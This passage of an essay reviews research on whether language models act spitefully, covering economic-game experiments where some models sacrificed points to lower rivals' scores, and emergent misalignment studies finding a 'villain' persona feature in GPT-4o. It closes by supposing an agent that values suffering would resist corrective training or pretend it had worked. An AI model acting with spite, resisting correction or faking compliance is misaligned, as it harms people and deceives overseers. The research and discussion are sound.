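Llama-4-Maverick moved towards the options that penalised its rival most, even at a loss to itself. In that game, a model that chooses D instead of A gives up 6 points and reduces the other model's score by 13, or about 0.46 points given up for each point destroyed. Players in Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment never had to pay more than 25p for each pound they destroyed. In another game, a version of Qwen 3 gave up four points to lower its rival's score after seeing an aggressive move.

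Other choices were harder to interpret. In one of the games, option A gave 5 points to the model and 7 to its rival, and option B gave 4 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B, giving up one point to reduce the rival's score by five. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B also reliably chose B, but its explanations described the choice as fair and good for both sides. Ramamoorthy and colleagues classify Mistral as the cooperative one, although the points alone don't distinguish it from the other two.

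The prompt also described the game as a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly stated who was ahead. A model that interprets this as an instruction to win has a good reason to hurt its rival even without spite. The money-burning experiments with people offered no prize for coming first, so they are better evidence of motive.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A spoiler would often reject offers to leave the proposer with nothing. Language models mostly do the opposite. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that versions of GPT, Qwen and Llama were willing to accept less than people were, with DeepSeek the only exception. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give away, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did.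 *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that ultimatum choices differ between models but can be predicted from the stakes and whether the opponent is a person or an AI.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games, three of cooperation and three of punishment. Reasoning made models less cooperative but less likely to punish people who broke norms. This pattern looks more like indifference to others than hostility.

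One result from punishment games does resemble spite. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had models contribute to a common pot and then pay to punish one another. When people play, the chance to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. With the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, because the models tended to punish those who had given most. Some people also punish high contributors, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. Revenge can't explain the models' behaviour, since the models that did this most started in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference. The paper's explanation is that the models reflexively target whoever stands out most, which would make this a crude habit rather than ill will.

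### A preference or a part?

Cook, Modig and colleagues argue in *What Do LLMs Want?* that language models aren't sentient, so they don't want anything and have only tendencies that resemble preferences. In bargaining theory, though, an AI that reliably gave up resources to make others worse off would have a spoiler's utility function whether or not it was sentient. The evidence that any AI does this reliably is weak.

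In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models playing the prisoner's dilemma often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. When the game was in Vietnamese and the stakes were very small, Claude 3.5 Haiku maximised the penalties it should have minimised, apparently because it misread the units. An observer who saw only its moves might have called it destructive. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the combination of model and language accounted for 17% of the variation in behaviour, more than payoff size alone. A fixed preference about who gets what shouldn't depend on the language of the prompt.

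There is direct evidence that models showing emergent misalignment are playing a role. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. The most influential one normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a cartoonish villain, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

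Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. Further training on bad advice makes the model more likely to play characters who would give such advice, and to show those characters' other habits too. If the threats are part of a character the model is playing, that fits the sarcasm and cartoonish villainy of many answers better than the idea that bad car advice created a new and considered wish to hurt people.

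The role is also easy to remove. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, though some bad behaviour outside the main test persisted. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when ordinary chat was mixed into the harmful training data, five of six models showed almost no emergent misalignment, and the sixth showed 18%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds that models master the narrow task before they turn malicious, which suggests that stopping training earlier would often prevent the malice.

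Spite is easy to bring about in AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave a model extra examples of well-behaved AIs in its initial training. The model behaved better at first, but narrow fine-tuning made it about as extreme as the other models. Wang and colleagues found that a feature associated with villainous characters was already becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misaligned answers. People can also deliberately train a model's attitude to others. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o into a "rational" and a "moral" version, and the moral one invested in its partner 99% of the time in a trust game. Nothing suggests that a spiteful version would be harder to make.

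A model playing a villain could do as much damage as one with a real preference for harm, if it controlled weapons or money while the role lasted. Today's cases differ from the Center on Long-Term Risk's main worry because these models did nothing to keep their malice, and a hundred or so ordinary examples removed most of it. An agent that valued other people's suffering as an end would have a reason to resist those examples or pretend that they had worked.
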